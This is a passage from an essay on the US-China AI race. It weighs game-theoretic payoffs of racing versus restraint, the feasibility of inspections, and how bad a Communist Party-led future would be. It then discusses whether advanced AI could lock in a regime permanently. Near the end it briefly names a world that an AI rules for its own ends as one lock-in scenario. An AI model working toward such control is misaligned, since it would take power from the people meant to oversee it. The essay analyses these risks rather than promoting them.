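With the numbers in the top row, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* calls its version a trust dilemma, because each country wants to hold back if the other does. With that paper's numbers, a country does better by holding back if the chance that the other will also hold back is more than one in nine.

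Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that their numbers support their conclusion better than they do. A country gains as much from racing alone as from mutual restraint, and racing is better if its rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If the rival copies the country, the choice is between mutual restraint, worth 3, and mutual racing, worth 1, so holding back is clearly better.

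In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited research that found no sign in China's public statements or investments of a race to build AI that matches the best humans at everything. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race could prompt China to start the very race America meant to win. But the public evidence might look the same if China had a secret project, and its intentions could change.

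An agreement would therefore need inspections. *The Manhattan Trap* is optimistic about these, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres and would look different from ordinary commercial AI. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Better algorithms and chips would also let developers do more with smaller data centres, so inspections would probably work best in the early years. Countries could instead threaten to sabotage any project that went too far, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this would only gain time. It could also start a war if one side attacked a data centre by mistake.

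### How bad would a future led by the Chinese Communist Party be?

Supporters of racing often assume that almost nothing could be worse than Chinese dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote an essay from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that calls such dominance the single greatest risk of AI. They describe the underlying fear as one of lasting world domination by a state that abolishes free elections and spreads human-rights abuses. The Chinese Communist Party's treatment of the Uyghurs shows what it can do to people who cannot remove it from power. With a decisive advantage, it could make such policies permanent and impose them on other countries.

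However, the Party has also raised living standards enormously and abandoned some of its worst policies. People in a very rich world under its rule might live comfortably, though without political freedom. Much repression comes from fear, so a leader who no longer feared rivals might repress people less. But the Party changed course mainly when leaders died or still needed one another's support, and AI could keep a leader alive and make that support unnecessary. The future might then depend more on one person's character than on the Party's ideology.

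How much this matters for the decision to race depends on the alternatives. Suppose a future led by democracies is worth 100, human extinction is worth 0, and a future led by the Party is worth something in between. Without a race, the chance of extinction is 10%, and if people survive, each side is equally likely to lead. With a race, the chance of extinction rises to 20%, but democracies lead in 75% of the futures in which people survive. Racing is the better choice only if a future led by the Party is worth less than 60. If half of the democratic victories, with or without a race, ended in a dictatorship as bad as the Party's, the threshold would fall to about 43.

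These numbers are invented, but they show where people disagree. Someone who thinks life under the Party would be little better than extinction should accept a lot of extra risk to prevent it, while someone who thinks it would be flawed but tolerable should accept very little. *The Manhattan Trap* cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. The comparison also depends on how long the Party's rule would last, because a bad government that people can eventually replace does far less harm than a permanent one.

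### Could a regime last forever?

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make a regime permanent. Past regimes changed because rulers died, successors had different ideas and officials slowly reinterpreted the founders' doctrine. A regime with advanced AI could preserve a digital record of its founders' values by keeping many copies and comparing them to correct errors. It could also check each AI official against a stored original and replace any that had diverged from it. If no rival could attack it, such a regime might last millions of years.

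A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 34 years. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would have to cut that yearly risk to about 0.07%. Eliminating succession crises and mutinies might achieve much of that reduction, but a single flaw shared by all its AI officials could still bring the regime down.

No institution has ever been dominant enough to lock in its rule, as Goldstein and Salib object. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that most of the world's powers might agree to create such an institution, with AIs that enforced a compromise between their values. Goldstein and Salib doubt that anyone would want such a strong bargain when ordinary treaties and laws are available. But countries that feared conquest might want one, because an ordinary treaty protects them only as long as the other side keeps it.

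The objection also doesn't rule out lock-in within individual countries. North Korea has never dominated the world, but the same family has ruled it since 1948, protected by its army and by China's reluctance to see the state collapse. If AI made revolts and coups impossible, many countries could have permanent rulers at once, and other states might leave them alone as long as they stayed within their borders. This would not be full lock-in, because a foreign power could still intervene.

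Goldstein and Salib also argue that fixed values might do limited harm, because markets can serve people's wants even if nobody's morals ever improve. They concede that this is less reassuring for anyone who thinks a good future needs more than satisfied preferences. The argument also depends on the people in charge having locked in markets and elections, which a dictator would have no reason to do.

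Few people have published probabilities for these scenarios. In 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan put the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He wrote long before today's AI, and nobody can test such a number against historical data. His estimate also leaves out permanent dictatorships in single countries and a world that an AI rules for its own ends. The chance of some kind of lock-in could therefore be a good deal higher than 5%, even if his estimate is right.
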